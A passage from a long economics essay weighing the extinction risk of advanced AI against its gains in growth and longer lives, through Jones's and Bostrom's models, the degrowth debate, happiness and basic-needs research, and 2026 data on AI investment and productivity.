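On the logarithmic curve, v increases by ln(c), where c is consumption relative to today. For v to rise from 6 to 10, consumption must grow about 55-fold (e^4), which takes 40 years. The total chance of extinction by then is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three. On the curve −1/c, with a constant added so that life is better than death, v equals 7c − 1. In that case v reaches 10 once consumption has risen by only 57%, so society should stop after 4.5 years, with a total extinction risk of 4%. On a curve that bends more sharply still, it should stop after 2.4 years, with a risk of about 2%.

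If the yearly chance of extinction is 2% instead of 1%, society should not start at all on any of these curves, because 2% × 6 is more than 10%. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up", and nobody knows enough about AI to choose between them. The calculation therefore cannot show whether the gamble is worth taking. But it does show that someone who accepts the logarithmic curve should go from accepting a one-in-three chance of human extinction to not starting at all if their estimate of the yearly risk doubles from 1% to 2%.

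### Why longer lives change the answer

In Jones's second model, society risks extinction only once, when it adopts the AI. The table shows the largest chance of extinction worth accepting. In two of the columns, AI also halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Utility curve | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
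|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost logarithmic | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| −1/c | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| Sharper still | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Even infinite wealth adds little utility on the lower two curves. On the −1/c curve, a year of life at today's American consumption is worth 6 units of utility, and no amount of consumption can raise it above 7. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would provide part of that last unit anyway.

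The value of extra years has no such ceiling, because each one adds another 6 or 7 units. At Jones's discount rate, halving the death rate raises expected future life from the equivalent of 50 years to about 67. A 75% chance of 67 years is worth as much as a guaranteed 50, so longer lives alone justify a risk of about 25%.

This is the best argument for taking risks with AI, but it assumes that longer lives require the dangerous system. If ordinary medicine or narrower AI tools could also halve the death rate, the acceptable risk would fall back towards the figures for consumption alone.

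If the future is discounted less and lifespans don't increase, the acceptable extinction risk falls towards zero on the sharper curves, because extinction destroys a future that now counts for more. If people live longer, the acceptable risk rises instead and can exceed 90%, partly because lower mortality in Jones's model makes the population grow faster forever. When he fixes the number of births and drops discounting entirely, doubling lifespans justifies a risk of up to 50%.

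Jones notes that he treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and many people would disagree. He also leaves out safety research and the option of waiting until AI is safer. His figures suggest that safety is worth a lot of money. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, or two and a half years' consumption. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) also find that it is rational to spend heavily on reducing the risk, and in some cases not to develop the technology.

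### What delay costs

Bostrom has calculated what we lose by waiting in two ways, with almost opposite results. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003) he considered the vast number of people who could live if humanity settled other galaxies, all of whom would be lost to extinction but only some to delay. If the future could last a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1% of it, so reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify waiting that long.

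In 2026 he counted only people who are already alive. About 170,000 of them die every day, and superintelligence might cure disease and ageing. He therefore compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette. If people now have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 with the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds, launching at once raises life expectancy as long as the risk x satisfies

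(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means any risk below 97%.

That figure depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. The figure also assumes a choice between building superintelligence now and never building it, but most people who want AI slowed don't want to stop it forever. If waiting makes AI safer, the added safety has to be weighed against the average person's roughly 2.5% chance of dying during each year of delay. At a 20% risk of catastrophe, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk to about 18%. At a 5% risk, it has to cut the risk roughly in half.

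Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually a few years at most, because a long wait is unnecessary if safety research progresses very fast and pointless if it progresses very slowly. He expects the fastest progress just after developers first have the finished system to study, so he often favors reaching that stage quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full release. Amodei uses similar reasoning when he claims that today's models are already worth studying closely, but he concludes that the slowdown should happen now. Bostrom's plan requires a company to leave its most valuable product unused while rivals catch up, and to keep anyone from stealing it.

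He lists ways a pause could backfire. Development might move to military programmes or less careful countries, cheaper chips might accumulate and cause a sudden leap when the pause ended, or a temporary halt might become permanent. These are real possibilities, but he doesn't estimate how likely they are, and limiting chips would make the leap smaller.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, calls Bostrom's position accelerationism and finds it abhorrent. In *Full speed ahead*, he writes that he is 58 and worries about dying in an AI catastrophe before he is 65. By Bostrom's reasoning, older people have more to gain from speed, but that depends on their chance of surviving the launch of superintelligence. Bostrom says that his analysis does not imply any policy on its own. In a reply to readers of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he describes the focus on existing people as one possible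 part of a more complex moral view. Anyone who gives even modest weight to future generations will accept much longer delays than he calculates.

### Whether faster growth could be safer

In *Existential risk and growth*, Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024) argue that faster technological progress usually lowers the total risk that humanity destroys itself. If people already have the means to do so, every year at that level of technology carries some risk, so stopping progress there is not safe. Faster progress shortens the time the world spends at each dangerous level. It also makes people richer, and richer people will give up more consumption for safety because they miss it less. In their account, risk rises at first and later falls. In a revised version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth with the least risk is typically above zero and may well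 be high.

Suppose the dangerous period lasts a century and carries a 0.2% risk of catastrophe each year, or about 18% in total. Getting through it in fifty years would cut the total to about 10%, but if hurrying doubled the yearly risk, the total would still be about 18%. New AI may be closer to this second case, because much of its danger comes from taking each step before anyone has checked the last one. Slower progress would then leave more time for checking without adding much risk.

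The second reason depends on the assumption that societies take risks because they are too poor to pay for safety. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* replies that fear of being conquered can drive dangerous spending at any level of wealth. AI companies are already very rich, and the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* blame competition for their inability to slow down. In an early version of the work, Aschenbrenner also found that catastrophe may be unavoidable if danger rises steeply with the size of the economy and research has diminishing returns.

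Neither reason requires the growth to come from more capable AI. Better vaccines and cheap clean power would also make people richer and shorten the time they face some dangers. This is therefore a strong argument against stopping technology in general, but only a weak one against slowing AI, which may be creating most of the new risk.

### Does opposing AI become opposing growth?

Some critics doubt that anyone could slow AI for long without also slowing growth. In simple growth models, AI that could replace human labour would raise growth rates tenfold or more. If those models are right, AI will eventually produce nearly all new technology and income growth, and pausing it now would be like pausing electricity in 1880, when it was also just one technology among many.

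How far this is true depends on the length of the pause. If AI would raise growth from 2% to 10% a year, a two-year delay would leave income about 14% lower from then on than it would have been without the delay. A twenty-year delay would leave it about 78% lower. Someone who supports a ban without an end date and expects AI to have such effects is giving up most possible growth, and should say so. Even then, income would be 49% higher than today after twenty years of 2% growth.

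Advocates of a slowdown can add that a limit on new models leaves the existing ones in use, and businesses have barely begun to adapt to them. It is uncertain how much growth that adaptation would bring, particularly if the limit worked by restricting chips, which are also needed to train robots. The comparison with electricity also leaves out the danger that AI might kill everyone, which nobody had reason to fear from electricity, even though it killed some of its early users.

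The same critics reply that human extinction is less exceptional than it sounds. Farming destroyed the world of many hunter-gatherers, sometimes through war and slavery, yet humanity went on, and AI systems might likewise carry on a valuable civilisation after humans. This argument depends on AI systems having experiences that matter morally, and nobody knows whether they would. It also can't support the claim that AI makes people better off, because it assumes that people no longer exist.

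### The comparison with degrowth

Others object that the case for pausing AI is the same as the case for degrowth, with AI in place of growth as the danger. Both ask people to forgo something good because of a large danger. Degrowth advocates can agree that income is useful, and pause advocates can agree that intelligence is useful, so the dispute has to be about how large the danger is and whether the restriction would reduce it. Both movements also need countries to act together, and both face the reply that more of what they want to limit would help solve the problem, since growth pays for clean energy and better AI could help researchers make AI safe.

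Environmental damage builds up from billions of ordinary activities, so a somewhat smaller economy does somewhat less of it. The feared AI catastrophe would instead come from a few very capable systems, and restricting those systems could prevent it while farms, factories and hospitals carried on. Most proposals for slowing AI would directly bind a handful of companies and their suppliers, whereas degrowth would change what whole populations produce and consume.

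They also differ in how long the restriction would last. A pause ends, in principle, when researchers can show that the next system is safe. Degrowth aims to shrink production in rich countries until resource use is sustainable, then keep it at that lower level. The difference is less clear for Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty, because nobody can say when its conditions for ending would be met.

In Jones's model, the −1/c curve supports degrowth in rich countries and implies that they should accept very little AI risk. The logarithmic curve favours both further growth and the gamble on AI, so someone who uses it to defend growth needs another reason to slow AI. On Jones's figures, a yearly extinction risk above about 1.7% (10% divided by 6) would be enough. Slowing AI would also be justified if waiting made it much safer, because people could then have most of the growth a few years later at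 a fraction of the risk.

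## Whether more income still improves lives

Growth and degrowth advocates disagree about whether extra income still makes life better for people who are already comfortable. Researchers have tested this by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives, and by checking whether richer countries are healthier, better fed and better schooled. The two methods sometimes give different results, even for poor countries.

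### The Easterlin paradox

In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin pointed out that richer people are happier than poorer people at any one time, yet a country's average happiness barely rises over the long run as it gets richer. This could be because people judge their income against their neighbours', so a pay rise makes them happier only if their neighbours don't get the same rise. People may also get used to what they have and start wanting more.

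The economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged the paradox in 2008 with data from many more countries. They found that happiness tended to rise as countries grew, and they found no income beyond which people stopped gaining. They also found that a given difference in income went with about the same difference in happiness between countries as within them. This is hard to reconcile with the explanation based on comparison, because if Danes mostly compare themselves with other Danes, Denmark should not be so much happier than Ethiopia.

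O'Connor (2026), in *The Easterlin Paradox*, answers that many critics have tested the short-run link between income and happiness instead of the long-run one. Happiness falls in a recession and recovers afterwards, so it moves with GDP over a few years even if it does not over several decades. O'Connor, who worked with Easterlin, wants researchers to estimate the long-run trends in income and happiness for each country and then compare countries. When the two of them did this for up to 123 countries, they found no statistically significant link between the trends among either rich or poor countries. Nigeria's GDP, for example, more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012, while its average life satisfaction fell. They treated 13 formerly communist countries separately, because surveys there began after the collapse and recorded only the recovery. This is reasonable, but it removes from the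 main comparison some of the countries where income and happiness rose together.

To explain why rich countries are happier, Easterlin suggested that the countries that industrialised first were also the first to protect workers and build welfare states. Their people may be happier because of those policies rather than their income.

Even on the largest estimate, according to O'Connor, an extra percentage point of growth a year would take about a century to raise average happiness by one point. That is a large gain, given that people would by then be only about 2.7 times as rich as they would otherwise have been. *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (Prati and Senik, 2026) finds that West Germans who left unemployment in the mid-1980s reported a rise of 0.9 points on a ten-point scale. Someone who believed the largest estimate would therefore have a good reason to want growth. Easterlin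 and O'Connor's other estimates are smaller and could not be distinguished from zero, but this does not show that there is no effect.

O'Connor reports that growth is more likely to make people happier where inequality is stable or falling and people continue to trust one another. There is also evidence that people lose more happiness in a downturn than they gain from growth of the same size, which is a reason to worry about plans to shrink an economy.

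### Richer and poorer people in one country

In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness rose with income only up to between $60,000 and $90,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth collected over a million reports of how Americans felt at the moment they were asked. In *Experienced well-being rises with income* (2021), he found that a doubling of income went with as large a rise in happiness above $80,000 a year as below it.

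Kahneman and Killingsworth reanalysed the new data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as mediator. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) found that the flattening occurs only among the least happy 20% of people. Knowledge at Wharton reports that this group's happiness stops rising at an income of about $100,000. In the middle group, happiness keeps rising steadily, and in the happiest group it rises faster above $100,000 than below. A plausible explanation is that money relieves some kinds of misery but does little for grief or depression.

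For most people, going from $100,000 to $200,000 seems to be associated with about as much extra happiness as going from $50,000 to $100,000. This fits the logarithmic curve much better than one with a ceiling. But the evidence compares richer and poorer people at a single point in time, and hardly anyone disputes that half of the paradox. Some of the benefit may come from being richer than other people, which not everyone can be. Cheerfulness may also help people earn more.

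A lottery avoids that last problem because winners and losers are alike on average before the draw. Prati and Senik cite a study of a lottery for the right to move to New Zealand. The winners' incomes rose substantially, and they said their position was better than before the move, but they did not report higher wellbeing than the losers. Either the money did not make them happier, or moving to a richer country changed how they used the wellbeing scale.

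### What "7 out of 10" means

In the surveys that Prati and Senik used, people rate their lives on an imagined ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. Someone who once answered 7 can feel happier now and still answer 7 if they have also come to think that a better life is possible.

When people's ratings of their lives stay flat as incomes rise, there are two possible explanations. Easterlin's, known as the hedonic treadmill, is that aspirations rise with income, so people are no happier. The other, called rescaling, is that people do become happier but rate their lives more strictly.

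Prati and Senik combined American ladder scores from 1959 to 2008. The average was 6.58 in 1959 and 7.28 in 2008, but most of the increase occurs where the data switch from one survey to another, and there is no clear trend within any of the three series. GDP per person almost tripled over the same period.

The surveys also asked people where they had stood five years earlier. In 1964, Americans rated their 1959 lives at 5.92 on average, below the 6.58 that people had reported in 1959. Prati and Senik interpret most of that gap as a change in how people used the scale.

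Some of the gap could be faulty memory. To estimate how much, about 1,600 Americans were asked to rate their lives and, two weeks later, to recall that rating. Few people's standards change in two weeks, so any difference should come from memory. The recalled ratings were 0.12 points lower than the original ones. Correcting for this raises the 5.92 to 6.04, which leaves 0.54 points for rescaling.

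The correction for 1964 depends on how the scale changed. If both ends moved up by 0.54, the 6.81 reported in 1964 equals 7.35 on the 1959 scale. If the bottom stayed fixed and the scale stretched, multiplying 6.81 by 6.58/6.04 gives 7.42. Prati and Senik repeat this step for each five-year interval. By 2008, satisfaction is about twice its 1959 level if the scale shifted, and about 2.5 times if it stretched. The second figure puts the average American at 17.2 on the ten-step 1959 scale.

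Small errors add up over nine such steps. In the shifting version, the total correction is 5.57 points. Raising the assumed memory error from 0.12 to 0.6, the highest value Prati and Senik test, would remove about 4.3 of those points (9 × 0.48). Satisfaction would still have risen, but by roughly a quarter rather than doubling.

The true error could well be larger than 0.12. People can probably recall how they felt two weeks ago, but when asked about five years ago, they may instead think of the smaller flat they lived in and conclude that they must have been less happy, as Easterlin suggested. Prati and Senik found that memory errors do not grow with time, but they tested this by asking 557 people in Britain about their past income, which is easier to remember accurately than a feeling.

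The best argument for the correction is that it makes sense of some odd scores. Ukrainians reported the same average satisfaction in 2023 as in 2018, despite the Russian invasion, but the corrected figure fell by almost two steps if the scale shrank. In France, raw scores made 2020, the year of the lockdowns, one of the happiest on record, while the corrected scores fell. People also report that their standards change. In one survey, 42% of Americans said their idea of the best possible life had risen over five years, and 20% said it had fallen.

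Changes in the corrected scores also match events such as marriage or a new job better than changes in the raw scores do. This support is weaker than it seems, because the corrected change relies on people describing both the present and the past in one interview, and someone delighted with a new job may remember the previous year as worse than it was.

Prati and Senik leave open whether rescaling explains the flat scores. The raw scores are right only if people's standards never change, while the corrected scores assume that people never get used to anything. They call both assumptions implausibly extreme and conclude that "the truth is likely to be in the middle". But that middle covers everything from hardly any improvement to more than a doubling.

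Even a large rise in happiness would not show that income caused it. Americans also became healthier and better educated over those decades, and O'Connor warns against relying on one country where income and happiness both happened to rise. The data end in 2008, before the recent decline in Americans' mental health.

### Basic needs

Another approach is to measure whether people have what they need rather than how they feel. Pritchett and Lewis (2026), in *Economic growth is enough and only economic growth is enough*, built an index of basics such as health, nutrition, schooling, shelter and sanitation for 167 countries. GDP per person accounts for about 81% of the variation in scores between countries. Ghana and South Korea had similar incomes in 1960. South Korea is now about eight times as rich as Ghana and scores almost 100 out of 100 on one version of the index, while Ghana scores 46.

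The result barely depends on what goes into the index. Pritchett and Lewis generated 100,000 alternative indexes with randomly chosen indicators and weights to find the one least related to income. GDP still accounted for a third of the variation in that index, which gave almost three-quarters of its weight to child wasting and air pollution.

The link weakens as countries get richer. At an income of about $6,450 per person, 10% more income is associated with an index about 4.6% higher, compared with 2% higher at $27,000. Pritchett finds in *Keeping the Gold in the Golden Rule* that there is little further gain among the richest quarter of countries, those above about $38,600.

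The table gives the percentage rise in basics for each 1% of growth, depending on who receives it. Pritchett and Lewis had to assume that households within a country respond to income the way whole countries do, an assumption they admit is heroic.

| Country | Everyone gains equally | Growth favours the poor | Growth favours the rich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Pakistan | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
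| Brazil | 0.43 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| Denmark | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.04 |

In Denmark, growth that favours the poor does about eight times as much to meet basic needs as growth that favours the rich, but in Ethiopia who gains from growth hardly matters because nearly everyone is poor.

Parrique goes too far in concluding from this research that rich countries "have already saturated the things that matter". An index of basics has a ceiling, since no country can connect more than 100% of its homes to electricity. Pritchett and Lewis also left out mental health and university education because these do not correlate closely with the other indicators. A treatment for dementia could matter enormously to Danes but hardly change Denmark's score. Pritchett takes no position on how much priority rich countries should give to growth.

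Pritchett and Lewis also do not test what causes what, though people who can suddenly afford food and clean water would very likely buy them. Their main exception is Equatorial Guinea, which has a high GDP from oil but meets basic needs poorly because its rulers kept the money.

Energy for Growth Hub's *More Electricity Means a Bigger Payoff in the Poorest Countries* (2026) applies the same idea to electricity. Across 140 countries, 10% more electricity use is associated with 2.5% more GDP in the poorest countries and 1% more in the richest. Some of this correlation must exist because richer people buy more electricity. A kilowatt-hour probably does more good in Liberia than in Louisiana, but investors prefer to supply AI companies in rich countries because those companies can pay.

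### Burn-Murdoch and Parrique

In June 2026 John Burn-Murdoch, the *Financial Times*' chief data reporter, argued in a column that growth had delivered nearly everything its critics want. The Straits Times reprinted it as *The shrinking arguments for slowing growth* (2026). Parrique went through the studies behind the column and replied in July. Besides the environment, they disagree mainly about poverty, pay and happiness.

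On poverty, Burn-Murdoch relies on the World Bank economists David Dollar and Aart Kraay, who found that the incomes of the poorest fifth rise on average at the same rate as everyone's. Reason's *The War on Economic Growth Is a War on the Poor* (2026) concludes that growth is not systematically biased against the poor, which is a fair reading. Parrique objects that a constant share of income does not prove that growth reduces poverty. But if poor people's incomes rise by 10% after inflation, those just below a fixed poverty line must cross it. His objection works only if the things poor people buy have risen in price faster than other things.

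He is more convincing when he says that the finding does not make growth the only or best remedy. Suppose the average income is $50,000 and the poorest fifth average $10,000, and so receive 4% of all income. Growth of 10% raises their average income by $1,000. A government could achieve the same increase by transferring 0.4% of national income to them. Doubling their income would take 4%, and matching a century of 2% growth would take about 25%. Redistribution can therefore replace a few years of growth far more easily than a century of it.

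Parrique also cites an estimate that only $0.60 of every extra $100 of world income between 1990 and 2001 went to people living on less than a dollar a day. This is compatible with Dollar and Kraay, because people who start with a tiny share of income get a tiny share of the gains even if their incomes grow as fast as everyone else's. But the estimate does show that growth is a slow way to help the very poorest. De Schutter wrote in TIME (2026) that growth "certainly won't solve global poverty". Pritchett's earlier work suggests otherwise. In countries where poverty fell a lot, nearly all of the fall came from higher typical incomes, and at most a few percent came from a better distribution.

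Burn-Murdoch writes that output and compensation have moved in "virtual lockstep". His American source, a report by Scott Winship, supports this for average pay. Between 1948 and 2022, output per hour rose 4.1-fold and average hourly compensation, which includes benefits such as health insurance, rose 3.9-fold. But an average can rise because a few people earn much more. The same report shows that from 1973 to 2022 productivity rose by 111%, while compensation for the median worker, who earns more than half of workers and less than the other half, rose by 50%. If median compensation had kept up with productivity, it would have been about 40% higher in 2022.

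A rise of 50% in half a century is slow, but it is not stagnation. The British figures that Parrique cites suggest much the same. Average income roughly doubled between 1980 and 2024, while the top tenth's share rose from 28% to 36%. By these figures, the top tenth's income rose by about 170% and everyone else's by almost 90%. These increases are hard to reconcile with both Parrique's claim that the economy grew for the benefit of a rich minority and Burn-Murdoch's claim that growth was evenly shared.

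Burn-Murdoch says that Americans' life satisfaction kept rising with GDP once researchers adjusted for changing standards. Parrique rightly objects that this presents the top of Prati and Senik's range as their finding. But he is wrong to describe rescaling, the change in the standards people use to score their lives, as close to Easterlin's own hypothesis. If Americans now judge their lives by stricter standards, they are happier than their scores suggest, which weakens the case against growth.

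Burn-Murdoch adds that growth builds trust in government. The study he cites found this across 166 countries, but Parrique points out that it found no effect on people's trust in one another.

### Did capitalist growth end extreme poverty?

Parrique also draws on Sullivan and Hickel's claim that capitalism made most people poorer from about 1500. They argue that lives improved only from the 1880s in north-west Europe and from the mid-twentieth century elsewhere, and they credit organised labour and public services for the improvement.

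Koyama accepts that European wages fell after 1500 but attributes the fall to the aftermath of the Black Death. The plague killed so many people in the fourteenth century that workers became scarce and their wages rose sharply, then fell back as the population recovered. London's wages were at their lowest before the plague, long before the supposed arrival of capitalism. Koyama adds that wages later rose in London and Amsterdam, where capitalism was developing, and fell in southern Europe, where older institutions survived.

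Sullivan and Hickel reply that the political and economic system also shapes population changes. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why wages rose in the most capitalist cities. Koyama's criticism is strong on European wages, but it doesn't address Sullivan and Hickel's evidence on heights and deaths in colonised countries, where conquest and forced labour could do great harm whatever happened to wages in London.

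In China, the trend in poverty depends on how it is measured. By the World Bank's old poverty line of $1.90 a day, extreme poverty fell from 88% in 1981 to zero by 2018. Sullivan and colleagues estimated the share of people who could not afford essentials, which the state had kept cheap. That share averaged 5.6% in the 1980s and reached 68% in 1995, after market reforms had raised prices. They are right that income figures miss cheap public provision. But Chinese life expectancy continued to rise in those years, which would be surprising if two-thirds of the population had lost access to essentials.

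### What would settle it

Prati and Senik recommend that surveys ask people every year how satisfied they are now and how satisfied they were a year ago, and at least once how satisfied they were two weeks ago, to measure memory error. Gallup dropped the question about the past from its worldwide survey in 2009 and brought it back in 2023, so researchers should eventually be able to correct the scores for many countries. They could then use O'Connor's test to see whether the corrected scores rise faster in countries where income rises faster. If they don't, rescaling can no longer explain the paradox. Even if they do, the treadmill could still account for part of the result, because nobody can observe satisfaction directly. Following the same people for decades, especially people whose income rises by chance, would help separate the effect of money from that of health or education.

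This evidence would not show how income from AI affects people's lives. Most of it comes from economies where people earned most of their income by working, and Burn-Murdoch himself warns that AI may favour capital over labour and the rich over the poor. Studies of income also would not measure what people gain from free chatbots.

Lost jobs could matter even more. In Prati and Senik's West German data, becoming unemployed lowered people's reported satisfaction by 0.84 points, on top of any effect of the lost income, while doubling household income raised it by only about 0.17. The income figure is probably too low, because surveys measure yearly changes in income poorly. Taken at face value, though, these estimates imply that if AI doubled everyone's income but put one person in five out of work, average satisfaction would not rise.

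## What AI investment has added to output and wellbeing

A company that builds a data centre adds to GDP during construction, even if the building later stands empty. If people then use AI to produce more with the same work, GDP rises again, and this gain could last. Other benefits, such as help from a free chatbot, barely count in GDP. Both supporters and critics of the buildout often mistakenly treat evidence for one of these effects as evidence for the others.

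### Spending on data centres

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). AI spending was a large part of the demand behind that growth. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that investment in computers and related equipment rose by 37.4% on the first official estimate.

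But much of that equipment is imported, and statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP. If a data centre costs $10 billion, including $6 billion of imported equipment, building it adds $4 billion to GDP.

The amount that imports subtract from AI's contribution to growth varies greatly from quarter to quarter. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports estimates by three Federal Reserve economists. In the last quarter of 2025, AI-related spending added 0.75 percentage points to annual growth, but imports offset 0.61 points, leaving 0.14. In the first quarter of 2026, the contribution after imports was 0.73 points, about a third of all growth. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that imports of computers and chips roughly offset investment in computers and software in the third quarter.

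These swings explain some contradictory headlines. The ING economist James Knightley calculates that technology investment accounted for 50.2% of American growth in the year to the second quarter of 2026, before subtracting imports. Gizmodo's *AI Added ‘Basically Zero’ to US Economic Growth Last Year* reports Goldman Sachs's view of 2025, which subtracts them. The subtraction only removes foreign goods that statisticians had already included in investment, so the imports do not hold the economy back, though some reports imply that they do. Those goods count towards GDP in the countries that make them, such as Taiwan. China has its own boom, and Capital Economics regards AI as a key driver of growth there too.

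The Federal Reserve estimates are rough because the national accounts have no line for AI. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) instead adds up spending on software, data centres, power facilities and computers. That total includes ordinary office computers and power equipment for factories, but leaves out the networking equipment inside data centres. Epoch AI counts only computer spending above its earlier trend. This isolates AI better but requires guessing what companies would have bought without the boom, which gets harder every year.

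No accounting exercise can show how much the economy would have grown without AI, because some of the builders would have worked on something else. Baker (2026) writes in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that businesses in several parts of the country cannot find construction workers, and that investment in structures other than data centres has fallen since the start of 2025. But rising share prices have made some households richer, so they spend more. Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* cites an estimate that greater wealth explains about half of the growth in consumption in 2025. Only part of that wealth came from AI, but the boom's true effect on growth could still be well above or below the accounting figure.

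### Productivity so far

Output per hour in American businesses rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. In the third quarter alone it rose at an annual rate of 3.6%, but quarterly figures vary too much to show a trend.

Researchers disagree about how much of this is due to AI. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge the effect small so far, because most of the recent pickup in productivity began before generative AI spread, but they expect large effects later. The economist Alex Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, saw signs of AI's influence by March 2026, after statisticians had revised the data upwards.

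If AI is raising productivity, the effect should appear first in the industries that use it most. FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026) finds that productivity in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived. But that sector is only about a twentieth of the economy, so five extra percentage points of growth there would add a quarter of a point to national growth. Soto and colleagues compared industries with high, medium and low exposure to AI and found that their productivity trends had stayed much the same. On this evidence, AI has probably begun to raise output in a few industries, and Carollo and colleagues are right about the economy as a whole.

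Companies outside the United States report much the same. American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey, completed in January 2026, of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of firms used AI, more than 80% reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, firms expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) also found that AI use among American firms was widespread but shallow, and that executives perceived larger gains than their firms' figures showed.

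Experiments, by contrast, find big gains. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the usual improvement at 20–60% in controlled studies and 15–30% in most workplace experiments. But these are gains on single tasks. If a programmer spends a third of the week writing code and AI cuts that time by 25%, it saves about 8% of the week. The company may still not release its software any sooner if the code has to wait for review. Firms also need time to reorganise their work, as they did with electricity and computers, so a small effect in 2026 does not rule out a large one in 2032.

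### The task-based calculation

Economists often forecast AI's effect by multiplying three quantities:

productivity gain ≈ share of tasks AI can do × share of those worth automating × cost saved on them.

Saving 10% on something that makes up 5% of the economy's costs saves 0.5% overall. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu applied this reasoning to AI in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the best-known calculation of this kind. He estimated that AI could affect about 20% of tasks and that 23% of these would be worth automating within ten years. Early experiments suggested a saving of 27% on labour. Labour was a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so the total saving on them was 14.4%. Multiplying these figures (0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144) gives a rise in total factor productivity of about 0.7% over a decade.

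More recent inputs give larger gains. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026) reports inputs from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, which assumes that AI affects 10–15% of GDP and that savings on labour rise from 25% to 40%. The last row of the table is a hypothetical case in which AI agents can complete a day's work by themselves. Every row uses Acemoglu's figure for labour's share of costs.

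| Inputs | Share of economy affected | Labour cost saved | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 4.6% | 27% | 0.7% |
| Penn Wharton, low | 10% | 25% | 1.3% |
| Penn Wharton, high | 15% | 40% | 3.2% |
| Capable agents, widely used | 30% | 50% | 8.0% |

Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) forecasts that AI will raise GDP by about 1.5% by 2035, near the bottom of this range.

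Anthropic reached a much higher figure from records of how people use its model Claude. It estimated that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to growth in American output per hour for a decade. The Decoder reports that Anthropic cut this roughly in half in January 2026, after allowing for tasks at which Claude fails. One point a year adds up to over 10% in ten years. Anthropic's figure is not directly comparable with those in the table, because output per hour also rises when companies install more equipment. It also relies on Claude's own estimates of how long each task would take a person, and leaves out time users spend checking and correcting the work after the conversation.

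*AI Economics* (2026) attributes the gap between Acemoglu's and Anthropic's estimates to the gain each uses per task. The share of tasks worth automating deserves as much attention, because raising it from 23% to 100% would more than quadruple Acemoglu's result. Since 2024, the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen so far that many tasks that were too expensive to automate may now be worth automating. Acemoglu can reply that companies automate the easiest tasks first, so the savings should shrink as AI moves on to harder ones.

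### Models with explosive growth

The task-based calculation produces a one-off gain and leaves out the possibility that AI will invent new products or speed up research. In models that include automated research, growth can keep accelerating. O'Neill and colleagues point out that low forecasts assume slow adoption of AI similar to recent models, while high forecasts assume AI that can replace human labour in general.

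Even among economic models in which AI does research, the results depend on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily progress in some tasks can make up for a lack of progress in others. Suppose research consists of two equally important tasks, and AI performs the first 100 times faster while people do the second at their old speed. If the elasticity is 2, research output rises about 30-fold and keeps rising as the AI improves. If the elasticity is ½, output almost doubles, and further improvement in the first task can't raise it beyond double.

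*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews several recent models in which growth depends on how easily some tasks can substitute for others (the elasticity of substitution). Jones and Christopher Tonetti assume an elasticity below one, so slowly improving tasks, or "weak links", hold back growth. In another 2026 model from the review, growth can still be explosive despite these bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. Forecasters therefore disagree about whether some essential work will stay at human speed for long.

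Mathematics has few weak links of this kind because a proof needs no laboratory, and AI has advanced very fast there. Carollo and colleagues cite the recent "apparent resolution" of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, as an example. A new battery or drug still has to go through physical tests. Robots might eventually run those tests, but someone would have to build them first.

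### What people would give up to keep AI

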